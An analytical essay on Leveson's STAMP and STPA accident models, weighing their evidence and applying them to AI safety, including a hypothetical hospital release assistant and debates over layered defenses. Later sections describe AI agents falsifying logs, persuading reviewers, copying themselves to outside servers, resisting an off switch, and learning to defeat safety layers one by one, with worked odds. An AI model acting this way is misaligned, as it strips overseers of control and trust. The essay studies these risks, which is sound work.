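Nobody knows for certain what happened to the lander, but Leveson gives the most likely sequence in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the thrust could tip the craft over. But the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew about this signal and did not regard it as a fault, but the software registered it as a touchdown. When the software started using the sensor data at a height of 40 metres, it shut down the engines. The lander fell and hit the ground at 22 metres per second, or about 80 kilometres an hour.

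Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that no component in this sequence failed in the engineering sense of not meeting its requirements. The legs unfolded properly, the sensors behaved as such sensors normally do, and the software stopped the engines when it received the signal that its programmers had been told indicated landing. She calls this a component interaction accident.

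In her account of the spacecraft accidents, Leveson mentions that the programmers were also required to guard against premature touchdown signals, although the requirements didn't describe the false signal from the unfolding legs. One could say, then, that the software failed to meet the broader requirement. Either way, the mistake was in what one group of engineers told another. A stronger leg would not have prevented the accident, and neither would a second copy of the software, which would have stopped the engines at the same moment.

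The European rocket Ariane 5 carried a backup guidance computer. On the rocket's first flight, in 1996, the main computer and the backup processed the same unexpected number and both shut down. The designers had intended each computer to respond this way because they were thinking of random hardware faults, where it makes sense to switch off the faulty machine and use the other. The rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence.

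Leveson concludes that reliability and safety are different properties. Reliability is the probability that something does what its specification requires, for a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, and it depends on the surroundings. In *Safety-III*, a paper about healthcare, she gives the example of firing a gun. This can be safe in an empty desert but not in a crowded shopping mall, though the gun is equally reliable in both places.

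A system can also be safe but unreliable. On old railways, a cable held up the arm of a signal, and if the cable snapped, a weight dropped the arm to "stop". Safety and reliability sometimes conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it may do more damage when it bursts, because the pressure inside is higher.

### Constraints, controllers and process models

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a problem of control. An investigator using it asks which part broke, and also why the people and machines responsible for keeping the system within safe limits did not keep it there.

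Those limits are called safety constraints. One constraint on the lander was that its engines must stay on until it reached the surface. Engineers start with constraints on the whole system and work down to its parts. Suppose a chemical reactor must never exceed a certain temperature, and its designers decide to cool it with a condenser. Water must then flow into the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. If a computer operates the valves, it must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open. An engineer who started with the valves and checked only that each one opened on command could miss this rule.

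Each constraint has to be enforced, and the control structure is the hierarchy of people, organisations and devices that enforce them. Commands and rules go down the hierarchy, and feedback comes back up. *Engineering a Safer World* describes the control structure for drinking water in Ontario. The Canadian federal government is responsible for a working public health system. The province sets the rules, funds the regulators and checks that they do their job. The local utility adds chlorine and measures how much remains in the water, which gives a quick sign of contamination. Laboratory samples are more accurate but take longer. If the province doesn't check on its regulators, nobody may notice that a utility has stopped testing properly, even if its pumps and pipes work.

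Each controller also needs a process model, a representation of how the thing it controls behaves and what state it is in. A thermostat's model may contain only the current temperature and the desired one. An air traffic controller's is much more complicated. The director of an oil company needs a rougher model, but it has to cover all the refineries. Many accidents happen because a controller's model no longer matches reality. At Three Mile Island, an indicator in the control room showed the electrical command to a valve rather than the valve's actual position.

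### One control loop on a ferry

In a control loop, a controller sends commands through an actuator, which changes the process, and a sensor reports the result back to the controller. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, illustrates how many places such a loop can break. The captain was the controller, and the constraint was that the doors must be closed before the ship left.

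| Part of the loop | What happened on the *Herald* |
|---|---|
| Pressure and instructions from above | To keep to the schedule, the first officer left the car deck before the ship sailed, as officers commonly did |
| Actuator | The assistant boatswain, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin |
| Sensor | The captain couldn't see the doors from the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light for them |
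| Process model | The captain believed the doors were closed |
| Command | The captain ordered the ship to leave |
| Process and surroundings | The car deck had no dividers to stop water spreading, and the ship was moving fast in shallow water |

An investigator who stops at the sleeping sailor will recommend discipline or better staffing. One who follows the loop also finds the missing light, which would have warned the captain no matter why the doors were open. The same analysis explains why the danger could go unnoticed. A few years earlier, a sister ship had crossed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived without incident because nothing turned the hazard into a loss.

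### How STPA looks for hazards

STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, applies these ideas before an accident happens. It has four steps, which an automated train door can illustrate:

1. **Define the purpose.** The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, such as the death of a passenger, and which hazards could lead to them, such as doors opening while the train is moving. They turn each hazard into a constraint.
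2. **Model the control structure.** They draw the door computer, the driver, the motors, the sensors, the control centre and the maintenance staff, with the commands and feedback that pass between them.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** They take each command in turn and ask in what circumstances it would create a hazard.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** They ask why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why the system might not carry out a safe one.

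The third step uses four questions. For the command "open the doors", the answers might be:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when safety requires it | The doors stay shut while smoke fills the carriage |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The doors open between stations |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The doors open just before the train stops |
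| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The doors stay open as the train pulls away |

The door motor works in all four examples. The first two also show why nobody can label a command safe without knowing the situation. One constraint allows the doors to open only when the train has stopped at a platform, while another requires them to open anywhere in an emergency. The designers have to decide who can tell the two situations apart, and how.

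*Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) describes an accident at Warsaw airport in which an Airbus A320's computers still registered the plane as flying after it had landed. The computers were programmed to block reverse thrust in the air, so they blocked it when the pilots tried to use it to slow the plane. The crew and the software had both followed their instructions.

STPA's questions are systematic, but the answers still depend on the analysts. If they leave the maintenance staff out of the control structure, they won't ask what happens when a mechanic disconnects a sensor.

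### Leveson's objections to the Swiss cheese model

Leveson argues that James Reason's Swiss cheese model differs only in its graphics from a much older picture of accidents as a row of falling dominoes. In both, one failure leads directly to the next until somebody gets hurt, and people prevent the accident by removing a domino or closing a hole.

One practical reason she dislikes chains is that investigators have to decide where a chain begins, and they often choose an event that is easy to fix or convenient to blame. In June 1972 a cargo door opened on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables, but the pilot had taught himself to steer with the engines and landed safely. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door. It made a change to stop handlers forcing the door shut,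 although investigators and a subcontractor's engineer had recommended changing the aircraft's design. In March 1974 the cargo door of a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, the floor collapsed, and 346 people died. The US aviation regulator ordered modifications that removed the hazard from every DC-10 only after this second accident.

Leveson also objects to the assumption that the slices of cheese, which stand for safeguards, fail independently. The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India handled methyl isocyanate, which reacts violently with water. It had valves and discs to keep water out, a refrigeration unit to slow any reaction, spare tanks, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas, a flare tower to burn what the scrubber missed, and a water curtain to catch the rest. An analyst who assumed that these safeguards failed independently, and so multiplied their chances of failure, would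 have called a disaster practically impossible.

But demand for the chemical had fallen and the company was cutting costs. Managers halved the maintenance and operating staff and turned off the refrigeration. The scrubber and the flare tower were out of service because nobody had maintained them, and most of the protective equipment also had design errors. An audit two years earlier had found the deficiencies, but the company never corrected them. In December 1984 water got into a tank, and the gas killed at least 2,000 people by conservative estimates. In the beta-factor model, the budget was the shared cause that affected almost every layer.

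Her other complaint is that the model focuses on failures and so leaves out unsafe interactions like those on the Mars lander and the Airbus. The natural way to improve a slice is to make it fail less often. For the lander, that would have meant more reliable contact sensors and software that responded to them more reliably, neither of which would have saved it.

A chain of failures is also a poor way to show a system drifting towards danger. Leveson's analysis of the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 starts decades before insulating foam hit the shuttle's wing. NASA had won funding by promising more launches than it could easily deliver. Successful launches raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch more often. Safety work delayed launches, so the same pressure encouraged managers to reduce it. Engineers kept finding and fixing problems, and people came to believe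 that the important ones had been fixed. The programme also lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in the decade before the accident.

Cutting safety work rarely causes an accident right away, so the cuts look harmless and further cuts become easier to justify. Leveson draws this as a set of feedback loops, because each effect becomes a cause of the next change. The engineer Jens Rasmussen, whom she cites, thought that people under pressure to be efficient tend to move towards the boundary of safe behavior. They usually find out where the boundary is only by crossing it, and even then they may not notice if nothing bad happens. A nurse who skips a check a hundred times without harm comes to believe that the check is unnecessary.

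### What the Swiss cheese model's defenders can answer

Leveson's criticism is unfair to Reason in some respects. She writes that his model concentrates on workers' errors and appears to leave out design errors. But Reason's latent failures include the decisions of designers and managers, which can weaken several defenses at once, and this is close to her own explanation of Bhopal. The assumption that defenses fail independently comes less from Reason than from people who multiply failure rates or look at the picture without reading his text.

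In their history of the Swiss cheese model, Larouzee and Le Coze similarly argue that it has systemic foundations and remains relevant because people in dangerous industries still find it useful. Reason revisited the model in a 2006 report for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, written with Erik Hollnagel and Jean Pariès. They presented it mainly as a way to explain and discuss accidents, and accepted that it has limits as a tool for detailed analysis.

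Hollnagel is also the main target of Leveson's 2020 paper. He had presented his later theory of accidents as an alternative to linear models, but she rejects it as another linear chain. If "linear" covers the domino model, the Swiss cheese model and Hollnagel's theory, calling a model linear doesn't help much in judging how useful it is.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson also concedes that the domino and Swiss cheese models are compelling because they are easy to grasp, and that STAMP has no equally simple drawing. A surgeon can learn from the Swiss cheese picture in five minutes that someone else should check the mark on the patient's knee, but learning to draw a hospital's control structure takes much longer.

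A defender of the Swiss cheese model could even fit the Mars lander into it by calling the incomplete requirement a hole in the design slice and the tests that missed it a hole in the next. But that description depends on knowing which requirement was incomplete, so it gives an engineer little help in finding the problem before an accident. Leveson's stronger claim is that STAMP leads people to ask better questions in advance, and researchers can test that by comparing methods.

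### Does STPA find more hazards?

Leveson says that analytical and empirical evaluations have shown her tools to be much more powerful than older ones. She and John Thomas report in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) that in comparisons on real systems, STPA found all the causes that older methods had found and many more, often involving software or interactions without failures. In some cases, they write, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found its cause.

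Finding the cause of an undisclosed accident is an impressive test, because it shows that a method can identify something that really happened. But Leveson and Thomas have an obvious interest in the result, and the analysts' skill may matter as much as the method. A team that is more experienced or spends longer on the task will probably find more hazards whatever method it uses.

Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner ran a more controlled comparison in 2015. They had 21 students apply STPA and two older methods, fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), to three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. The students identified more software safety requirements with STPA, but beginners needed more time for it. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use. The experiment shows that STPA can help people without years of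 practice in it, but not that experienced engineers would benefit as much. Identifying more requirements also doesn't necessarily make the list better.

A 2019 comparison was less favorable to STPA. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same system for preventing cars from hitting the vehicle in front, and concluded that the two methods gave similar results. This single case study can't settle the question either, but it is a reason to doubt that STPA always finds much more than FMEA.

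Investigators can also use STAMP after an accident. Leveson describes a hospital where a nurse did not give a patient a medicine needed before surgery. The nurse had never had to give it before similar operations, and nobody had told the nurse that this new procedure required it. The usual conversation before surgery did not cover the medicine, the electronic record did not say who was responsible for it, and everyone assumed that somebody else had given it. The same thing happened three times before investigators applied methods based on STAMP and found these causes. A simpler investigation might have stopped at the nurse's omission. This explanation is better, but it does not prove that STAMP reduces accidents. To show that, researchers would have to follow many hospitals or factories that used different methods and count the accidents in each.

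For now, the evidence makes it reasonable to add STPA to older methods, especially for systems with a lot of software, but not to replace them with it. The distinction between reliability and safety is better supported, because it doesn't depend on how well STPA performs. A single accident in which no part failed is enough to show that reliable parts can make an unsafe system.

### Two arguments against motivation-only safety

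The redundancy argument is about what happens if an AI's goals fail. Leveson's work supports a different argument, which is that safety depends on how machines, people and organisations interact, so an AI whose goals never failed could still take part in a disaster. The lander's software, for example, would have shut down the engines just as promptly if it had followed the touchdown signal even more faithfully.

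Her argument also counts against only adding layers of protection. The rule that blocked reverse thrust at Warsaw was a safeguard, and it worked as designed. Leveson notes that the complexity of redundant equipment has caused accidents that might not otherwise have happened. A new safeguard that gives commands is another controller. Its process model may be wrong, and its commands may conflict with those of other controllers. Its designers therefore have to work out when its actions would be unsafe, as they would for the machine it is meant to protect people from.

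## Applying system safety to AI: what a well-motivated model leaves open

Several writers have applied Leveson's distinction between reliable parts and safe systems to AI, and some go as far as to conclude that an AI model can't be safe or unsafe at all. Jeffrey Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error* compares a model to a hard disk. The manufacturer can say how often the disk fails, but the failure rate isn't enough to tell whether the disk is safe. The disk is dangerous if it holds the only copy of a hospital's patient records, and much less so if it holds one of several copies in distant data centres.

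Snover, a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wrote the essay in March 2026 after attending a workshop on STAMP, Leveson's accident model. His favorite example is an app from the television comedy *Silicon Valley* that labels a picture either "hot dog" or "not hot dog". However capable the model inside it is, the app can only give one of those two answers. The same model could kill someone if it were recommending diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor to check them.

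This disagreement is partly about definitions. If only systems can be safe, a Friendly AI writer can restate the old claim as "no system that contains a superintelligence is safe unless the superintelligence has good goals." The hard disk example doesn't refute that version. To refute motivation-only safety, critics have to describe a system that does harm even though its AI has good goals.

### What a controller needs besides a goal

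In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. He also adopts her four conditions that any controller, human or machine, must meet. A controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints it must enforce, a way to act on the process it controls, a way to observe that process, and a model of how the process behaves.

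Friendly AI is a programme for meeting the first condition. But an AI can have a good goal without knowing what is happening in the world.

Dobbe illustrates the conditions with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. The Dutch data protection agency found that the officials had used an automated risk classification system. In Dobbe's analysis, the system relied on illegitimate inputs, had no model of what a false accusation would do to a family, and operated without safeguards. If its designers had included the families' finances and health in their model of the process, they would have seen the need for a constraint, such as a proper way to contest the verdict.

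*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives AI examples of an unreliable part in a safe system and a reliable part in a dangerous one. AI weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but aircraft can usually fly safely because crews receive live measurements and train for sudden changes. A face-recognition system that rarely makes mistakes can help a malicious government persecute people.

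He wrote this second piece as a reply to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose glossary defines a system as one or more models plus components such as an interface or a content filter. The definition leaves out the user. Someone who uses it will think of better filters, but may not think of training users or banning a particular use.

Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He bases this on one of Leveson's lessons, that serious software accidents nearly always start with wrong or missing requirements and seldom with coding errors. Nobody can write complete requirements for a product that is supposed to do almost anything. "Oxymoron" is too strong, and Dobbe softens it himself. His answer to whether such systems are fundamentally unsafe is "In some ways, yes." He is more convincing when he advises engineers to often choose a simpler, narrower model whose job they can specify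 where lives depend on the result.

### Who was supposed to catch the mistake?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) is an influential list of ways machine-learning systems could cause accidents, sorted by where the technical design went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) matched three of those problems with real cases to see how much the list explained.

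The first problem was safe exploration, which means learning without doing damage. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian, and the test driver, who was supposed to take over in such a situation, was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check afterwards how their drivers behaved, but rarely did. A Tesla driver had died in Florida in 2016 when his car, in "Autopilot" mode, failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from a bright sky. He could have braked at any time. US accident investigators found that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods, and that its steering-wheel checks did not keep them engaged.

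Raji and Dobbe write that the investigators named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause of the Tempe crash. Dobbe's more careful 2022 chapter gives the driver's behavior as the probable cause and the company's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Either way, the driver's attention was one of Uber's safeguards, and Uber did little to maintain it.

A cancer centre in Houston illustrates the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise an AI when good feedback is scarce or expensive. The centre spent $62 million over five years on a treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson, but no doctor ever trusted it enough to use it on a real patient. Privacy laws prevented Watson from using patient records, so it based its advice on official guidelines and journal articles. The advice was often too general to be useful, and Watson adapted badly to new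 discoveries. In 2018, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines because of a new drug, although the trial results covered only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Those four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

For the remaining problem, harmful side effects, Raji and Dobbe object to the assumption that designers mean well. Netflix released viewing data to improve its recommendations and faced a lawsuit over its subscribers' privacy. An AI that faithfully served its developer's wishes would have served them against the subscribers too, so "aligned with whom?" is a question that good behavior by the model can't settle. (Yudkowsky wanted an AI that was good for people in general, which avoids this objection in principle.)

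These few cases are hand-picked, and they don't show that the component is unimportant. A car that recognised the pedestrian or the truck would have saved a life. But both companies were testing or selling cars whose perception they had good reason to expect would sometimes fail, and neither had made sure that someone would catch the failure. None of the cases involves an AI with goals, so they support Dobbe's point about observation and models but are a weaker test of claims about motivation.

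### "Safe AI" or safe use of AI

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in dependable computing, want AI developers to shift entirely from "safe AI" to "safe use of AI". The first means making the model itself trustworthy, and the second means building a trustworthy system around an untrusted model.

The second approach works better when less of the system is AI. In a self-driving car, engineers can treat the AI as a black box and check its output with conventional software they understand. A logistics system has a definite purpose, so they can identify its hazards and work out how dependable each part must be. The approach is harder to apply when a product is little more than a wrapper around a language model, and harder still when the model is a general agent that writes software or does research. In those cases people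 often can't say in advance what a correct answer looks like, so the check will probably need AI as well.

That is a serious weakness, because AI models often make the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for AI checkers that are different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. But if developers had an equally capable and more reliable model, they would presumably use it for the job itself. The request makes most sense for tasks where checking is easier than doing, such as confirming that a timetable has no clashes.

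They also urge developers to "stop trying to align AI models", because they consider it intractable to align a system whose workings nobody can see. This doesn't follow from the rest of their argument. An engineer who builds a dependable storage system from cheap disks still prefers disks that fail less often. They also call internal tuning of models welcome and necessary. If external checks for general agents are as difficult as they say, developers need the agents to behave well most of the time so that the checks have fewer failures to catch.

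Snover acknowledges that the alternative is unfinished. He wants engineers to learn a component's flaws, decide whether those flaws matter in a particular use, detect them when they appear, and limit the damage. A disk comes with failure rates and shows warning signs before it breaks, but an AI model has no comparable specification sheet, and engineers cannot reliably tell when it is about to invent a fact. They are also still working out what a safe fallback would be.

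### A well-meant release on stale information

Suppose a company makes software that calculates medicine doses for hospitals, and an AI assistant decides when to release each new version. The assistant wants exactly what its operators want, which is to deliver useful improvements and never endanger a patient.

At nine in the morning, version 41 passes its tests. At half past nine an engineer makes a late change, which creates version 42, and new tests begin. At ten the assistant opens the latest test report, which shows that everything passed but doesn't include the version number. The assistant approves the release, and the release pipeline sends version 42 to the hospitals. At half past eleven the new tests fail, because version 42 multiplies some children's doses by ten.

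STPA, Leveson's method for finding hazards, breaks the example into these elements:

| Element | In this example |
|---|---|
| Loss | A patient receives a dangerous dose |
| Hazard | Hospitals run a version that has not passed its tests |
| Controller | The AI assistant |
| Controlled process | The release pipeline and the software it delivers |
| Process model | "The newest version has passed", which stopped being true at half past nine |
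| Missing feedback | The version number on the test report, and notice that the code has changed |
| Unsafe control action | The assistant approves a release while the newest version has not passed its tests |
| Constraint | The pipeline must deliver a version only if that same version has a passing result |

The tests worked, the report was accurate about version 41, and the pipeline delivered what the assistant had approved. But the report didn't include a version number, and training the assistant to care more about patients would not have fixed that omission.

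A defender of motivation-only safety could reasonably argue that an assistant that really cared, and was clever enough, would have wondered how old the report was and looked for recent changes. A more capable assistant would avoid many accidents of this kind. But its caution helps only if it can see the record of changes or ask an engineer about them, and somebody has to arrange that access. The company also has a simpler fix, which is to have the pipeline compare two version numbers. This check requires no intelligence and works even if the assistant forgets to consider the report's age.

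Asking STPA's other questions about the same command reveals further hazards. If the assistant withholds approval from an urgent repair, hospitals keep running software with a known fault. If it approves a version before nurses are told about a redesigned screen, they may misread a dose. If it halts a gradual release halfway, two wards in one hospital may calculate doses differently.

The new constraint can also cause harm, much as the rule against reverse thrust did at Warsaw airport. When the test server is down, no version can pass, so the pipeline blocks even a repair that would save lives. The company therefore has to let someone override the rule, and it has to decide when they may do so. Whoever has that authority, human or AI, needs good judgment and good motives, so goals still matter even with the constraint in place.

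### What analysts found when they used STPA on AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, examined whether STPA needs changes before analysts can use it on machine-learning systems. They chose three real projects with very different kinds of AI:

- In the Netherlands, developers were designing a linear regression model to warn doctors that a premature baby might be developing sepsis.
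- In Canada, researchers were developing a reinforcement-learning algorithm to adjust insulin doses in an artificial pancreas without a human decision each time.
- Artists were using models that turn text into images to make storyboards for videos.

For the sepsis project, the lead researcher met the developers and relied mainly on a published paper. For the insulin project, she met two researchers every month for eight months. For the storyboards, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. She then worked through the STPA steps for each project, drew nine control diagrams in all, and checked the hazards she identified against the literature and with experts.

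Most of the method carried over. The step that identifies unsafe control actions needed little change, but the analysts had to widen what counted as a loss to include things like privacy, comfort and an artist's creativity. They also found that an AI's place in the control structure can change with the rules for using it. The sepsis alarm is feedback to doctors if they may ignore it, but in effect it controls what they do if the hospital requires them to act on it, even though the model is the same.

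Rismani and colleagues also describe an accident that testing the sepsis model alone would miss. Even if the model did well in an accuracy audit, a doctor could misdiagnose a baby by trusting an imperfect alarm too much. Another hazard has no close counterpart in traditional uses of STPA, where a system's abilities stay fixed. If developers retrain an AI or people find new uses for it, safeguards that suited the earlier version may no longer be enough.

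The study turns these lessons into a guideline called PHASE, and shows that the method can be used on such systems and identifies plausible hazards. It doesn't show that PHASE finds more hazards than another method would, because nobody analysed the same projects with another method. The results also depend on what the analyst chooses to include, and none of the three projects involved the kind of AI agent that worries Friendly AI writers.

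*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) comes closer to that case. The leading AI companies say in their safety frameworks that they look for hazards through expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts, but they don't describe a systematic method. Mylius applied STPA on paper to a published scenario in which an AI agent does research inside an AI company. He listed the ways each command in the company could be unsafe and traced four of them to possible causes.

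Compared with an unstructured discussion, the method made it easier to see how technical and human weaknesses combine. For example, an agent can talk a reviewer into approving bad work only if it can communicate with the reviewer and the reviewer is open to persuasion. The method also exposed dangers that arise during normal work, such as a team delaying an emergency shutdown because it is under pressure to finish its research. Each cause remained linked to the loss it could lead to, so analysts could see which parts of their work to redo after a change.

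Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis "may" miss. His caution is justified because no second team analysed the same scenario without STPA. He also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. As evidence that the effort is manageable, he cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of its services. They found defects, and catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

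Later studies have extended the method. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets its steps for controllers that learn their behavior through training. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that itself performs hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies include a report emailed with unresolved errors and two documents that the tool silently attributes to different versions of a model. Both hazards resemble the stale test report, and neither requires an AI with bad intentions.

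### When the component becomes the controller

A superintelligent agent that ran a company's research, wrote its software and advised its directors would be more like the controller of the whole system than like a hard disk, which has no influence over the engineers who install it. The sepsis alarm already moves some way toward that role when a hospital makes it compulsory. The hot dog app stays harmless because it has only two possible outputs, but a superintelligence with the same restriction would have little commercial value.

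A constraint also needs something that can enforce it. Analysts usually write constraints by negating hazards, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes. If the hazard is that an AI copies itself to outside servers, the constraint is that it must not, but this doesn't identify anyone who could stop the AI. In the hospital example, the pipeline can enforce its rule because the assistant can't rewrite the pipeline. If the company gives it that ability, the rule lasts only as long as the assistant wants to keep it. Yudkowsky's tripwires had the same problem.

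The four conditions that Dobbe lists for controllers also apply to people. To control a superintelligence, people would have to know which limits to set, see what it was doing, understand it well enough to predict the results, and be able to intervene. They might be unable to do any of the last three. Someone trained in STAMP could reply that STAMP still applies, and that the system clearly shouldn't be built because the control structure is inadequate. Dobbe likewise thinks that system safety can help people decide whether to use AI at all. This advice is sound for anyone who can follow it, but it won't protect people if a competitor builds the system anyway.

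A 2026 essay that borrows the title of Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, takes the objection seriously. In 2024, its author worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute on models of how people might lose control of AI. The essay accepts that AI differs from other dangerous technology because it can "act back" on every level of the hierarchy meant to control it. An agent could falsify the logs its developer relies on, lobby the regulator, or spread propaganda among the voters who elect the government. Analysts then face a security problem as well as an engineering one.

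The essay's main reply is that people would probably lose control through a series of events, not in a single moment. For example, a company automates its research, leaving fewer employees who could notice or report a problem. With less scrutiny, the company makes a reckless decision about where to use its AI, and the AI gains more influence over the people who might have reversed that decision. Each step weakens the next defense but also gives somebody a chance to interrupt the process. Analysts can look for those chances by asking how well each controller, from the developer up to the courts and the public, can sense, understand, decide and act. A regulator, for instance, may receive every report it needs but lack the staff to read them.

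This is a good answer if control slips away over months or years, but it is much weaker in a hard takeoff, where the whole sequence might happen too fast for regulators to respond. The *Engineering a Safer World* essay quotes Leveson's own warning that safety standards can take years to develop and may lag behind the technology.

The essay also expresses hope for virtuous cycles, in which people use AI to strengthen the hierarchy. AI tools could help governments anticipate new dangers, trace which system took a particular action, or warn people that another AI was deceiving them. But these tools become controllers too, and a guardian AI with bad goals could be worse than none. The essay acknowledges that using AI to oversee AI depends on whether people can rely on the right abilities when they need them. The more authority a company or government hands to such systems, the more its control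 structure depends on their goals. Yet good goals alone would not have enabled the hospital's assistant to recognize that its report was out of date.

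## The objection that a capable AI is not a random failure

An AI with bad goals might look for ways past each safeguard, as a burglar who has climbed the fence looks for an open window. The assistant that released the wrong version of the hospital's software was not trying to do this, and the engineers' case for layers rests mostly on equipment that can't, such as a relief valve that sticks. This difference gives defenders of motivation-only safety their best reply.

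### A search for the holes

Yudkowsky sets out the reply in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional conversation between a computer security expert and a philanthropist. The expert imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰, different inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of these make the program misbehave. A machine trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but somebody who understands the program might. An engineer who measures how often a safeguard fails on random inputs therefore learns very little about how it will hold up against an attacker.

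The expert also considers hiding a password file behind seven keys in different parts of the computer. A thief who has found the first two has probably discovered how to read the whole disk, and so can find the other five. All seven keys can fail for the same reason, and the thief is looking for it. Similarly, an amateur might encrypt a message with twenty homemade codes in a row, thinking that they can't all be breakable. Yudkowsky expects an intern at the US National Security Agency to break all twenty in an afternoon.

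A better design stores only a "hash" of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can calculate from the password but that nobody can feasibly reverse. A thief who reads the file still doesn't have the passwords. Yudkowsky wants a main defense of this kind, one that works by itself, rather than "a series of weaker fences".

Extra layers can even do damage. In 1926 the designers of Germany's Enigma cipher machine added a wheel that sent each letter back through the other wheels to be scrambled again. *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a website that hosted much of Yudkowsky's writing about AI, explains that no letter could then be encrypted as itself, which was extremely useful to codebreakers. The multiplication rule for safeguards doesn't account for this danger because it holds only if adding a layer leaves the others as strong as before.

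In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky applies the argument to AIs that are more capable than people. He compares their plans to the design of an air conditioner, which someone in the thirteenth century could study in full without seeing why the air comes out cold. People understand their own minds poorly, so he expects a superintelligence to find ways of manipulating them that they wouldn't recognise even while watching. He concludes that confining an AI works only if the AI is relatively weak.

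He has little faith in the other usual layers either. An AI that checks another AI's designs might let a dangerous one through in return for a share of the gains. A detector for bad thoughts loses its value if developers train the AI against it, because the training partly rewards thoughts that are harder to detect. Tests on weaker AIs may also miss the worst problems, because an AI may not consider overpowering its makers until it has a real chance of success, and by then a mistake would be fatal.

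### A thousand tries

If three independent layers each stop nine attempts out of ten, one attempt has a 0.001 chance of getting past all three. The risk builds up over many attempts, as it does over many self-modifications, and after 1,000 attempts the chance that at least one has succeeded is about 63 percent. This assumes that the AI starts afresh every time. If it can instead tell which layer stopped it, and a trick that has worked once keeps working, it can defeat the layers one by one. Each layer then blocks nine attempts on average before one gets through, so the AI needs about 28 attempts in all, counting 27 failures and the final success.

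| Attempts | Chance of success, starting afresh each time | Chance of success, keeping what worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 11% |
| 30 | 3% | 63% |
| 100 | 10% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Practically certain |

Learning thus cuts the number of attempts needed for a 63 percent chance of success from 1,000 to 30. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that layered filters that stopped ordinary attacks often failed against attacks designed to get through layers. They still consider defense in depth a sound principle.

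A very capable AI might not need any failed attempts. If it can predict how each layer will respond, it can search for a plan in private and act only when it has one that works.

### Why run the search at all?

Yudkowsky's preferred answer is to build an AI that never starts looking for a way out. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* turns this into a design rule: people and their AI should never come into conflict. If developers rely on disconnecting an AI from the internet, they are planning for it to search for a connection and fail, so they have to anticipate every route it might find. They might forget that a computer can produce mobile phone signals through its pattern of memory accesses. The article adds that the real escape route would probably be something else, because people have already thought of any route they can write down.

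The rule allows backups, but the plan must not depend on them. No engineer would run a reactor they expected to melt down just because it had a containment shell. If the AI tries to escape, its makers should be astonished and find out which of their assumptions was wrong.

The principle is much harder to follow than to state, as the example of an off switch shows. An AI that wants to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist. If its makers also make it want the switch to exist, it will still want nobody to press it. If they make it want people to be able to press the switch whenever they like, it has a reason to influence whether they want to press it. If they make it want to shut down once somebody has pressed the switch, it may first build a second AI to fetch the coffee. Arbital calls implementing the principle "a major open problem". The principle is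 a good aim, but a developer who can't yet follow it may run the search by accident, and the backups would then matter a great deal.

In *My Objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope questions whether developers face an opponent. He accepts that a security expert's way of thinking would suit an AI that already had bad goals, but argues that the training process is not an adversary. He is right, though this answers only part of the argument. Yudkowsky's security expert says that optimization matters more than hostility, and training does select strongly for whatever scores well, as proxy gaming shows.

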